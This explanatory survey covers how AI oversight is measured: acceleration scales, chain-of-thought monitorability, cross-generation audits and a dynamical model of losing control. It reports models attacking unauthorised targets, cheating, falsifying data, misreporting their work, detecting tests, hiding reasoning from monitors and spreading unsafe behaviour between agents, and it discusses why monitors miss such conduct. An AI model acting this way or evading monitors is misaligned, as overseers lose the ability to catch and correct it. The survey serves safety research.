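Another scale measures capability by how much a model helps a company build better AI. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a "3x AI" as one as useful to an AI company as having its employees work three times as fast. Overall progress speeds up by less than that, because research also needs computing power. The post's guess is that a 3x AI would speed up total AI progress about 1.6 times and a 10x AI about 3.2 times.

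The post prefers this scale because its author isn't confident that task length will be the key variable, and has a better sense of what a given speed-up would mean. It offers a rough conversion, with several question marks: about 4 hours of task length for a 3x AI, 2 days for a 10x AI and more than a year for AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. The two scales already seem inconsistent. A horizon of a working week would put GPT-6 Astra beyond the 10x level, but METR's estimate for Anthropic is only about double the earlier rate of progress. These figures are for different companies with different baselines, so they don't refute the conversion, but it isn't reliable enough to turn one kind of threshold into another.

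Self-reports disagree even more. Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though METR got this figure from informal polls and interviews. The definition is also a problem. A reader commented on the post that companies now use AI to produce and evaluate training data, which employees working twice as fast might not be able to replace. The author replied that the scale covers only work that employees would typically do, and conceded that this made it less precise.

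METR has moved towards asking about acceleration directly. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks and asked whether it would dramatically accelerate the company's research, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Evaluators can apparently find it hard to tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold, even with deep access to the company.

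### The oversight gap

These scales measure what models can do, but oversight can also fail because nobody does enough of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The paper distinguishes the oversight achieved from oversight capacity, which is the understanding, staff and tools available. A company with an excellent monitor could still have a wide oversight gap if it decided that reading the alerts took too long.

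Automation could narrow or widen the gap. AI might free researchers to spend more time on review, and its logs make its work easier to audit than a person's. But it could also overload reviewers and erode their skills, as in oversight saturation. Faster progress would also raise the stakes of each decision and so require more oversight.

If reviewing a piece of AI work in detail takes a fraction f of the time a person would have needed to produce it, people who review everything themselves can speed up by at most a factor of 1/f. METR applied this reasoning to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It thought detailed review probably took more than 10% of the time in at least some areas, which would rule out a tenfold speed-up there with full human review. At f = 20%, the limit is fivefold, so a team that became ten times as fast would have to leave at least half of its AI's work unreviewed or have another AI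 review it. Employees who really were 12 times as productive could review everything only if review took less than about 8% of the time they would have needed to do the work themselves.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. Several would help to measure the oversight gap, including how researchers spend their time, how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions, what permissions AI systems have, and how many incidents of AI subverting its instructions are discovered. The most direct is probably a retrospective check of how many errors review missed, though Chan and colleagues expect it to take companies the most effort. These metrics could reveal failing oversight in a company whose horizon ratio looked safe, but they would not identify a single point at which control breaks down. Chan and colleagues deliberately track changes in the demand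 for oversight instead of its absolute level, because people disagree about how much oversight is enough.

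## Repeating the same tests on successive models

With any of these scales, a researcher has to measure capability before estimating how oversight changes with it. A simpler design skips that step by running the same test with the same overseer on successive generations of models and looking at the trend. If a monitor catches 95% of one model's unwanted actions, 90% of its successor's and 80% of the next one's, a company can see that its monitor is becoming less effective against newer models without knowing the size of the capability gap.

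When successive models are tested with the same overseer, the trend shows how soon a company will need a new overseer. It doesn't show whether oversight is becoming less effective overall, because a company would normally upgrade its overseer too. To find that out, a researcher would have to test each model with the best overseer available at the time, but then couldn't tell whether a change in the results came from the model or the overseer.

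*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a tightly controlled version of the design to study training. It compares three open models, with 4 to 24 billion parameters, before and after training, using the same twelve tasks and three monitors. Any change in score must come from the training or from chance, and using three monitors makes the results depend less on any one of them. Nobody can control a comparison between two generations of a commercial model this well, because the developer changes the size, data, training and sometimes the architecture all at once.

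### What has to stay the same

Small changes in a test's wording can affect the results more than a change of model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Astra would attack targets outside the scope of a simulated cybersecurity exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. If the testers had clarified the instructions between two generations, the newer model would have looked far safer even if both models behaved the same under identical instructions.

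Safeguards have a similar effect. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. When OpenAI gave both models a policy on when to ask for confirmation, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's without the policy and less than three times with it. Either comparison is fair, but a series of tests that included the policy for some models and not others would be misleading.

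Graders also change. OpenAI has increased the number of misalignment categories that its monitor tracks from 6 to 11, so the current monitor can flag behaviour that had no category before. OpenAI warns that scores from its older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones. It also says that its comparison values may come from a later version of an earlier model, so results listed under the same model name may come from different versions. AISI found that raising an agent's computing budget also changes how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance.

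A newer model can score better than an older one just because of how the test prompts were chosen. OpenAI used attacker models to write one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules) to defeat its past models, and says it therefore expected those models to do worse. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a random 10% of prompts. If testers keep only the prompts that the older model failed, its failure rate on the test is 100% and the newer model's is 10%. A trend on such a test means little until testers add a third model that they also didn't use to choose the prompts.

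Scores near a test's minimum or maximum hide further change. In OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, where text that a model reads contains malicious instructions, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The gain is less than four percentage points, but the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On a related test Astra scored 99.99%, so its successor has almost no room to improve. OpenAI has retired two older tests for this reason, so they can't be used to compare later models with earlier ones. A measured failure rate of zero also hides change, because even after 20,000 runs without a failure, the true rate could be as high as about 0.015%. That might matter for a model that performs millions of tasks.

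### Series from developers and the UK's AI Security Institute

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published results from several tests, each run on both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran the test involving data labels, and OpenAI ran the others.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misalignment flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
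| Tried to get around a barrier or warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Made misleading claims about its coding work | about 4 times Astra's rate | not given here |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

For misleading claims about coding work, OpenAI states the ratio between the two models in words and plots the rates in a chart.

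The first row comes from the most careful comparison. OpenAI took old coding tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier conversation fixed, and had each model produce the next turn while another model simulated its tools. If both models were equally likely to be flagged, a split as uneven as 73 to 34 would occur less than once in a thousand trials.

A drop in flags is still ambiguous, because the number of flags depends on two things:

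share of runs flagged = share with unwanted behaviour × catch rate

The monitor judged misalignment by reading the models' chains of thought, and it flagged Astra 47% as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor's catch rate had also fallen to 47% of its earlier value, Astra would have misbehaved as often as its predecessor, ignoring false alarms. A lower catch rate seems unlikely to explain the whole decline in flags, since Astra also did better on tests that score its actions. But OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra's reasoning reveals less, so some of the improvement in the first row could come from the monitor missing more misbehavior. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

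By contrast, AISI's main result, reported on 28 September 2026, was that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The 12% in OpenAI's system card seems to come from an earlier run of the same evaluation, which is another reason not to treat any of these rates as a fixed property of the model.

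These figures measure how often the models took unauthorised action, not how often an overseer would have caught it. They still matter for control because the more often a model attacks, the smaller the share of attacks an overseer can miss while keeping undetected attacks equally rare. If the overseer caught 95% of attacks, attacks would get past it in about 0.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 1.5% of Astra's. Lowering Astra's share to 0.3% would require cutting the overseer's miss rate from 5% to about 1%.

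AISI's simulation and OpenAI's test with a planted target both give a model a very hard cybersecurity problem and a tempting target that it has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked far more often than Astra in one test and far less often in the other. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on environments built to match its own test, though it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training generally. Perhaps that training carried over to one situation better than to the other. Anyone who had seen only one test's results would have been wrong about which model attacked more in the other.

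A longer series from AISI is nearly flat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports figures that AISI published in July 2026 on how often models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among Anthropic's models, it was 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs, which gives it a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so differences this small could easily be noise. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol had stood out for cheating in METR's tests.

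OpenAI's records of real use go back further. EleutherAI notes that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors reported deception in about 4.8% of production traffic for o3 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2. Real traffic avoids the artificiality of a test, but the comparison between models is not controlled, because people use newer models for different work.

### Monitorability

Researchers have studied monitorability across models more thoroughly than any of these measures, and their results conflict. One reason is that they measure different things. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, use a score that multiplies the monitor's success on two kinds of case:

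g-mean² = catch rate × (1 − false positive rate)

Most of the tests add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can detect the hint's influence from the chain of thought. The monitor's score is its catch rate multiplied by the share of innocent runs it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that tosses a coin scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. The score treats both kinds of error alike, so a monitor with an 80% catch rate and 20% false positives scores 0.64, the same as one with a 64% catch rate and no false positives. A company with thousands of innocent runs to check would much prefer the second monitor.

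A chain of thought can disclose an influence only if the model writes it down. The answer also may not depend on the written steps, in which case a monitor could read them perfectly and still learn little about why the model acted as it did. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) measured how much answers depend on the written steps in 25 open models.

Each of Xin's problems starts with four letters in four boxes and lists between 2 and 24 swaps. The model writes down the contents of every box after each swap. Xin replaced one of these written states with a wrong but possible arrangement and let the model continue. If the model relies on its written steps, it should continue from the altered state and reach the resulting wrong answer. It could ignore the edit if it has worked out the answer internally.

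The answer followed the edit 16 to 18% of the time in the smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 97 to 100% of the time in the largest, with 14 billion. The rate also rose from 27% to 98% across three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and from 7% to 73% across three sizes of Meta's Llama 3. For the Qwen3 models, Xin fitted the curve

y = ℓ + (1 − ℓ) / (1 + e^(−a(log₁₀ N − b)))

where y is the share of answers that follow the edit, N is the number of parameters, ℓ is the floor, a sets the steepness and 10ᵇ is the size at which y is halfway between the floor and 1. The midpoint came out at about 1.07 billion parameters.

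Much of this rise reflects ability, since a small model that can't track the swaps will also fail to carry an edit through correctly. Across all 25 models, the share of answers that followed the edit correlated at 0.99 with the accuracy of the written steps. Xin therefore looked separately at the problems where a model had made no mistake before the edit. The rise remained on those problems but was considerably less steep, with the smallest Qwen3 models following the edit 39 to 44% of the time and the largest 97 to 100%.

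By contrast, *MonitorBench* (Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for chain-of-thought monitors, found that more capable models tend to be less monitorable, according to Xin. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had reported a related pattern, in which larger models often depended less on their written reasoning.

OpenAI's own series of monitorability tests also shows a decline. The tests give monitors the chain of thought alone, the actions alone, or both, and OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability for Astra compared with earlier models. Monitors with access to both also did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, according to the card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Chains of thought become less reliable for monitoring as models gain control over what they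 contain, and a measure of that control rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra, according to Forkast.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. OpenAI's alignment tests suggest that Astra breaks restrictions less often than its predecessor. But what Astra is able to do is more relevant to control than how often it breaks restrictions, because control is supposed to work even if the model's aims are bad.

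### How task difficulty could explain the conflict

Xin's explanation is that a chain of thought is informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. None of the capable models in the study could solve problems with four or more swaps unless they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their average accuracy was 4.1%, compared with 4.2% for a random guess among the 24 possible arrangements. On problems with only two swaps, however, accuracy without written steps rose from 9% in the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest. Xin expects models to eventually rely less on such short chains as they learn to do the work internally.

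This means that the difficulty of a fixed test changes from one model to the next. Suppose a test takes eight steps, and three generations of models can do one, four and ten steps internally. The first may be too weak to use its written steps reliably, the second depends on them completely, and the third can do without them. Monitorability on the test would rise and then fall. Xin's largest models may be at the peak of such a curve, while OpenAI's may already be past it. The equation above cannot represent this fall, because its curve can level off but cannot turn downwards.

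The explanation also suggests measuring, alongside monitorability, how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks this way than earlier models could. It cites AISI evaluations suggesting that the time horizon without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. Tenfold growth is about 3.3 doublings, which would take more than three years at the yearly doubling that earlier benchmarks suggested. The two estimates may not use the same tests, but if the new one is even roughly right, the earlier evidence that models can do little without visible reasoning is now much less reassuring.

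Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder test questions, whereas Xin's account might lead us to expect the reverse. A likely reason is that a hard question doesn't necessarily make the misbehaviour hard. A model may need pages of reasoning to solve a maths problem but none to copy an answer from a hint. Monitorability depends on whether the misbehaviour itself needs written steps. This fits the observation in *MonitorBench*, as Xin reports it, that monitorability is higher when the decisive factors shape the intermediate reasoning and not just the final answer.

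Xin's result has limited bearing on control. A model has nothing to hide in the swap problems, and the prompts show it exactly how to write out each step. The models tested have at most 14 billion parameters, and Xin switched off Qwen3's extended reasoning mode. The study is good evidence that small models can do the real computation in their written steps, but it is little evidence about whether a large model would write down a plan that it had reason to conceal.

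### Training and architecture

Two equally capable models can differ in monitorability because their developers trained them differently. Xiong and colleagues tracked two small models during reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and the right format. Monitorability usually rose quickly in the first 300 training steps, then levelled off or declined slightly. Averaged over both models, the g-mean² score rose by 0.11 in the early phase of training on mathematics, then fell by 0.04 from its peak. Training one of the models on science questions slightly reduced its monitorability on science.

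Training data affected monitorability more than task performance did. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's peak score was 0.542 after training on a mixture without instruction-following exercises, and 0.639 when those exercises were added as a second stage. The link between task performance and monitorability was weak and sometimes negative. A more capable model could therefore be more or less monitorable than its predecessor, depending partly on the developer's choices about data.

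Xin found that post-training had almost no effect on how much Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters rely on their written reasoning, changing the measure by at most 0.03. This doesn't contradict Xiong and colleagues, who attribute most of their gains to more predictable responses and closer attention to the prompt, rather than to stronger reliance on the written reasoning.

An earlier OpenAI paper by Guan and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), also reported early gains that did not last. Xiong and colleagues credit it with identifying the length of the reasoning as an important influence. They describe monitorability as a property of the model being read, independent of the monitor's abilities. This definition is convenient, but any measured score still depends on which monitor is used. METR's monitors with longer time horizons caught more, so a stronger monitor could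 make an unchanged model look more monitorable.

Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI says it had not seen in previous models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, and it is still investigating the cause. It has found that the increase correlates with growth in what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning.

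Astra's architecture reportedly changed as well. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says the model uses looped Transformers, a design that worries several safety experts. They mainly fear that other companies will copy the technique and take it further, until nobody can read their models' reasoning. Forkast blames the design for making Astra's own reasoning less legible. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the increase in control, but outsiders can't check this without a version of Astra that lacks the new design. Until someone separates these causes, the fall from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra should not count as a measurement of the effect of extra capability alone.

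The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* nevertheless says that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely be unable to do the job companies now give it. That could well be right, given how large the drop seems to be. But a forecast from one pair of models depends on whether the cause of the drop persists, and OpenAI hopes to reverse at least part of the change in future training.

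### A grid of models and audits

The ambiguity in OpenAI's flags, between better behaviour and worse detection, affects every series in which an imperfect overseer does the counting. EleutherAI proposes a way to reduce it. Instead of scoring each new model with the audit of its day, developers would also score new models with old audits and old models with new ones. The results form a grid. The figures in this one are invented:

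| | First audit | Second audit | Third audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Middle model | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Newest model | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The models are improving, but mostly on the problems that the company has known about longest. From the oldest model to the newest, the rate falls by 70% on the first audit but by only 23% on the third. If the company published only each model's result on the audit current at the time, it would report 2.0%, 2.4% and 2.7%, and its models would seem to be getting worse.

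The top row shows how much of the oldest model's unwanted behaviour each audit missed. The model hasn't changed, so if the third audit finds unwanted behaviour in 3.5% of runs, the true rate is at least 3.5%. The first audit found 2%, so it detected at most 57% (2/3.5) of the unwanted behaviour. The second found 3%, so it detected at most 86%. Both shares would be lower if a fourth audit found more. If each new audit kept adding half as much as the one before, the row would level off at 4%, and the first audit would have detected half of the unwanted behaviour.

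The calculation relies on the extra findings being real. If 0.5 percentage points of the third audit's 3.5% were false alarms, the limit for the first audit would be 67% instead of 57%. A later audit might also put the model in situations that never arose when people used it, and find failures of no practical importance. EleutherAI therefore wants developers to test old models on a representative sample of the work those models did at the time. It expects the scores in a row to level off then, and audits to miss the most when leading models start doing work they have only just become capable of.

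A row that levels off is encouraging only if the auditors' methods are still improving. It would also level off if those methods had stopped improving, and EleutherAI concedes that the two cases may be hard to tell apart. A sufficiently capable system might even influence which kinds of misbehaviour the auditors found, though it would have to do so consistently across old and new models.

EleutherAI finds some support for its idea in Anthropic's model cards. Each recent card reports "misaligned behaviour" scores for the new model and several older ones, taken from automated audits based on a toolkit called Petri. When EleutherAI followed one model from card to card, the model's score tended to rise with newer audits. We would expect this if the earlier audits had missed something.

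The support is limited, however. Anthropic updated the audit and changed the AI judge from card to card, and a stricter judge could give an unchanged model a worse score. EleutherAI also had to read the values from bar charts, with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 points. The scores run from 1 to 10 and don't represent a share of runs, so the 57% calculation can't be repeated with them.

The cards also show how fast models improve on a fixed audit. EleutherAI subtracts 1, the best possible score, from each result and finds that the remainder halves about every four months. A fall from 2.0 to 1.5 therefore counts as a halving, although the raw score drops by only a quarter. As in the invented grid, though, an old audit mostly tracks problems that the developer already knows about. After allowing for the rise in scores with newer audits, EleutherAI reads the overall trend in misbehaviour as roughly flat.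 OpenAI's deception figures suggest a modest decline, and EleutherAI thinks the truth probably lies between the two.

To fill in a grid properly, companies would have to keep old models, old audits and the settings in which people used the models. The settings may be the hardest part, since many agents search the web and nobody can easily restore the web of two years ago. Delay is a more serious limitation for estimating a breakdown point. The newest model has no later audit to compare with, so its own audit could have found any share of the problem, up to 100%. To deal with this delay, EleutherAI suggests that companies could use older, better-understood models to develop new AI, and wait to rely on the latest ones until later audits have checked for what the first ones missed.

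## A dynamical model of how oversight could be lost over time

A trend across model generations can reverse if its causes change. EleutherAI published a mathematical model of those causes in August 2026. AI systems do a growing share of the work of building new AI, and some of that work makes the next systems harder to oversee. In EleutherAI's model, control depends on whether such work spreads faster than people and well-behaved systems can find and repair it.

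### The parts of the model

The model divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into two pools: cooperative labour, which makes the next systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative labour, which makes them harder to oversee and correct. Each kind tends to produce successors like itself. EleutherAI counts by task, so an AI system that misbehaves on 5% of its tasks adds 5% of its labour to the uncooperative pool. Human labour is a third pool that stays the same size and therefore matters less as AI labour grows.

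Leakage is uncooperative labour that people and cooperative systems produce by accident, for example when a model learns the wrong lesson from its training. It goes only one way, because mistakes rarely make a system more cooperative. Self-propagation is the rate at which uncooperative labour reproduces itself, relative to cooperative labour. At a rate of 1, both kinds of labour reproduce equally fast.

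Detection coverage is the share of uncooperative behaviour that developers have documented through monitoring and audits. Repair fixes documented problems, for example through retraining, filters or usage restrictions. Evasion reduces coverage. Uncooperative systems cause some evasion deliberately, and the rest occurs because automation keeps creating new kinds of failure that nobody has learned to look for.

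### Why automation serves as the clock

People disagree about how fast AI will automate its own development. EleutherAI avoids the question by measuring time in growth of AI labour instead of months. If A is total AI labour and A₀ is its starting value, the clock is

σ = ln(A/A₀)

One unit of σ passes each time AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7. If AI labour doubles every five months, one unit takes about seven months.

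This works because of an assumption about growth. The uncooperative pool grows at a rate Λ·A·F_u and the cooperative pool at Λ·A·F_c, where Λ is the overall pace and F_u and F_c describe how new labour divides between the pools. With F = F_u + F_c, the clock advances at a rate of ΛF. The uncooperative share, q, changes at a rate of Λ(F_u − qF). Dividing the second rate by the first cancels Λ:

dq/dσ = F_u/F − q

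A fast takeoff and a slow one therefore follow the same path at different speeds. The full model multiplies the right-hand side by 1.75 because new systems also replace old ones. This makes the share approach its final value sooner but doesn't change that value.

### The equations and a simple steady state

In EleutherAI's central estimate, people and AI systems have the same leakage rate, k, and are equally good at building monitoring tools. The main equations are then

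G = k(1 − q + h) + uq
F_u = (1 − f)G
F = 1 − q + h + uq − δfG

Here h is human labour divided by AI labour, and u is the relative self-propagation rate. G is all the uncooperative labour, from leakage and from the existing pool, that would enter the next generation without repair. Repair removes a fraction f of G. A fraction δ of what repair removes is lost, as when a filter blocks an output, and the rest becomes cooperative labour, as when retraining corrects a model.

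The repaired fraction changes over time and depends on three stocks, each measured per unit of AI labour: documented problems that still need repair (b), repaired problems (s) and evasion (e). A prime means the rate of change per unit of σ.

b′ = c(1 − q + h)/F − ρb − b
s′ = ρb − s
e′ = c₀ + acq/F − e
f = s/(b + s + e)

Here c is the productivity of monitoring work, ρ is the repair rate, a is the advantage of evasion over monitoring, and the constant c₀ represents the new blind spots that come with growth. The last term in each of the first three equations reflects that a constant stock shrinks relative to a growing amount of AI labour.

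A simpler case shows how the parts interact. Suppose that both pools propagate equally well (u = 1), repair destroys no output (δ = 0), human labour is negligible (h = 0) and f is constant. Then F = 1, and the uncooperative share stops changing when q = (1 − f)(k(1 − q) + q). Solving for q gives

q = (1 − f)k / (f + k − fk)

For k = 0.06, the uncooperative share of labour settles at 19% if repair catches 20% of the uncooperative labour, and at 8% if it catches 40%. Without repair, even a small leakage eventually brings the share to 100%, because no labour returns from the uncooperative pool.

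Under the formula, the uncooperative share could rise even if nobody becomes worse at building cooperative systems. EleutherAI puts today's share at 5%, the repaired fraction at 28% and leakage at 0.062. It assumes that people still contribute five times as much to AI development as AI systems do, so uncooperative systems have little influence on their successors. If human labour became negligible while the repaired fraction and leakage stayed the same, the share would be about 14%.

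In the full model, the repaired fraction falls as the uncooperative pool grows, because evasion increases and monitoring decreases. With the central values, the model gives a repaired fraction of about 19% and an uncooperative share of about 25%.

### Results

That 25% is two and a half times the 10% that EleutherAI, somewhat arbitrarily, uses as its threshold for high risk. On the central path, AI labour matches human labour after about a year. The uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years later, when AI labour is ten times human labour, and passes 20% more than five years after parity. Nothing special happens at parity, and the trends that decide the outcome begin before it and continue long after, so EleutherAI argues against planning for a single moment of "handoff" to AI.

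Some companies may already be further along than this timetable suggests. Parity means that AI has doubled the pace of progress, and the model starts from a speed-up of only 20%. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled since October 2025. If AI labour caused the whole increase, the company would be close to parity now.

The table shows the changes that would each bring the final share on the central path below 10%.

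| What changes | Central value | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from AI labour | 0.062 | about half |
| Relative self-propagation | 1 | below 0.7 |
| Monitoring effort or effectiveness | as today | about 3 times as much |
| Repair rate | 1.27 | about 6 times as high |

Companies can most directly change the last two. Even an extremely high repair rate leaves an uncooperative share of about 8%, because developers can repair only the problems they have found. Improving only the human side, for instance by reducing leakage from human work, delays the rise in this share but doesn't lower its final level. EleutherAI tentatively concludes that investment in safety should be about three times as high.

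EleutherAI also ran the model many times, drawing seven uncertain parameters at random from ranges it considered plausible. In 35% of these runs, the share ended below 10%. Many failures came sooner than on the central path. Of the runs that ended above 20%, a quarter had passed 20% within about five months of parity.

The 35% depends on the ranges EleutherAI chose, so it is not a probability that control will last. Leakage probably matters most. Under the stated sampling rule, about 37% of the draws have leakage below 0.03, which is low enough for control to last on the central path. The match with 35% is partly a coincidence, because the other parameters vary too, but a lower range for leakage could easily have produced a result in which control lasts in most draws.

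### What observed misbehaviour reveals

Developers see only the misbehaviour that their monitors detect, so EleutherAI tested a simple rule that compares observed misbehaviour at parity with today's level. In the sampled worlds where it is at or below today's level, 60% end well, compared with 29% where it is above. The same rule separates the worlds better when AI labour is five times human labour, with 79% and 22% ending well.

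A rise in observed misbehaviour would still be a poor warning sign. Those percentages imply that a rise at parity would occur in about 88% of the worlds that end badly, but also in about two-thirds of those that end well. At five times human labour, it would occur in about 93% of the bad worlds and nearly half of the good ones. A government that halted AI development whenever observed misbehaviour rose would often do so unnecessarily.

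The rule works only because evasion takes time. A new group of uncooperative systems has to do some work before it can develop better ways to hide, and its efforts add to an existing stock of blind spots. Observed misbehaviour therefore usually rises with the true rate, though by less. On the central path, the equations imply that observed misbehaviour would settle at about 8% while the true share was 25%. Because 8% is below the 10% line, an official who relied on the observed figure would wrongly conclude that everything was fine.

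A clean record is even harder to interpret. For every sampled path that ends well, EleutherAI found one that ends badly but whose observed misbehaviour rate stays within two percentage points of the first path's rate throughout. A high observed rate is more informative, since an observed rate of 20% means the true rate is at least 20% if the monitors raise no false alarms.

### Weakly measured inputs

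The estimate of today's uncooperative share starts from an observed rate of 2.5%, based on OpenAI's monitoring of deception in real use and Google DeepMind's Gram audits. In those audits, Gemini models sabotaged about 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, but the rate fell to fractions of a percent in more natural versions of the scenarios. EleutherAI assumes that monitors detect half of all misbehaviour, which doubles the estimate to 5%. Catch rates in monitoring experiments range from about 30% to 90%. Organisations detect about 43% of cyber intrusions themselves, though this is a loose analogy.

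Nobody has measured leakage directly. EleutherAI assumes that today's share is stable and works out how much leakage would keep it there. Ignoring the small amount of output that repair destroys, the calculation is

0.05 × 6 = 0.72 × (5.95k + 0.05)

The 6 is AI and human labour combined, in units of AI labour, and 0.72 is the fraction that repair misses. This gives k ≈ 0.062. If today's true share were 2.5%, the same calculation would give k ≈ 0.031 and bring the final share just under 10%. An observed rate of 1.25% instead of 2.5% would therefore change the central result from high risk to marginally safe, and both rates fall within EleutherAI's range of 1–5%.

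The value for evasion is even more of a guess. EleutherAI gives uncooperative labour a twofold advantage, mainly because getting caught is worse for an uncooperative system than one missed detection is for a monitor. It says it has no strong reason to choose 2 over 10.

The pace of AI progress cancels out of the equations, but it still affects the results through these inputs. EleutherAI estimates the repair rate by comparing the doubling time of AI labour, five months, with the halving time of known misbehaviour in Anthropic's audits, roughly four months. If AI labour doubled every three months, which is within its range, and misbehaviour still took four months to halve, the repair rate would fall to 0.75. With all other parameters at their central values, the uncooperative share would then climb towards 100%, so a faster takeoff is safe in this model only if repair also speeds up.

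### Whether misbehaviour spreads

The model's most questionable premise is probably that all misbehaviour is self-propagating. Most misbehaviour today, such as a false claim to have run a test, does little to make the next model misbehave. EleutherAI uses the assumption as a crude way to represent its expectation that misbehaviour will spread more effectively in future. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagated itself, the final uncooperative share would be about 1.5% instead of 25%.

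Other evidence suggests that bad behaviour can spread between AI agents that are already running. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) propose an epidemic model in which one agent adopts an unsafe strategy by accident and others copy it. They tested four model set-ups on 20 scenarios. Agents carried out prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of tasks they took over after another agent had started to misbehave. The agents were also more likely to continue such work than to obey a direct request for the same harmful action.

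The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen naturally, because the researchers supplied the unsafe work themselves. But a real incident motivated the experiment. As Wu and colleagues recount, an investigation by METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines a separate case, using 13,661 edits that agents made to public wikis, and attributes shared habits, such as fashions in usernames, to agents copying one another.

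These results fit EleutherAI's prediction that researchers will find misbehaviour passing between models or sessions. They don't provide a value for self-propagation, which mainly concerns what one generation of systems passes on to the next. An agent can pick up a bad strategy from a message board and lose it when its session ends. For that strategy to matter in the dynamical model, it would have to affect the data, code or methods that developers use for later systems.

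### Whether the two pools propagate equally

The assumption that neither pool has an advantage rests partly on the "strategy-stealing" argument that cooperative systems can copy any effective way of spreading that uncooperative systems find. However, Dan Hendrycks, whose work EleutherAI cites, argues that uncooperative systems will probably propagate better. Independent tests find that current models can't yet replicate on their own in the real world, though replication is only one way for behaviour to spread.

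Once human labour is negligible, uncooperative behaviour can sustain itself without leakage if (1 − f)u exceeds 1. With today's repaired fraction of 28%, u must exceed about 1.39. EleutherAI sampled values only up to 1.35, so a slightly wider range would add worlds in which repair at today's rate could not contain the problem, even if leakage stopped completely.

A single constant value may be the wrong choice anyway. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models aligned systems, which accept a cost to benefit people, and self-directed ones, which don't. In normal times, the reproductive advantage of an aligned system is proportional to

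rB − c

where B is the reward that people can give, c is the cost of being aligned and r measures how well people direct their rewards to aligned systems. If people can't tell the two types apart, r is 0 and alignment is a disadvantage. If they distinguish them perfectly, r is 1 and alignment pays whenever the reward exceeds the cost. Self-propagation would then depend on how well oversight works. EleutherAI treats the two separately, so its model could miss a feedback in which worse detection also helps uncooperative systems multiply.

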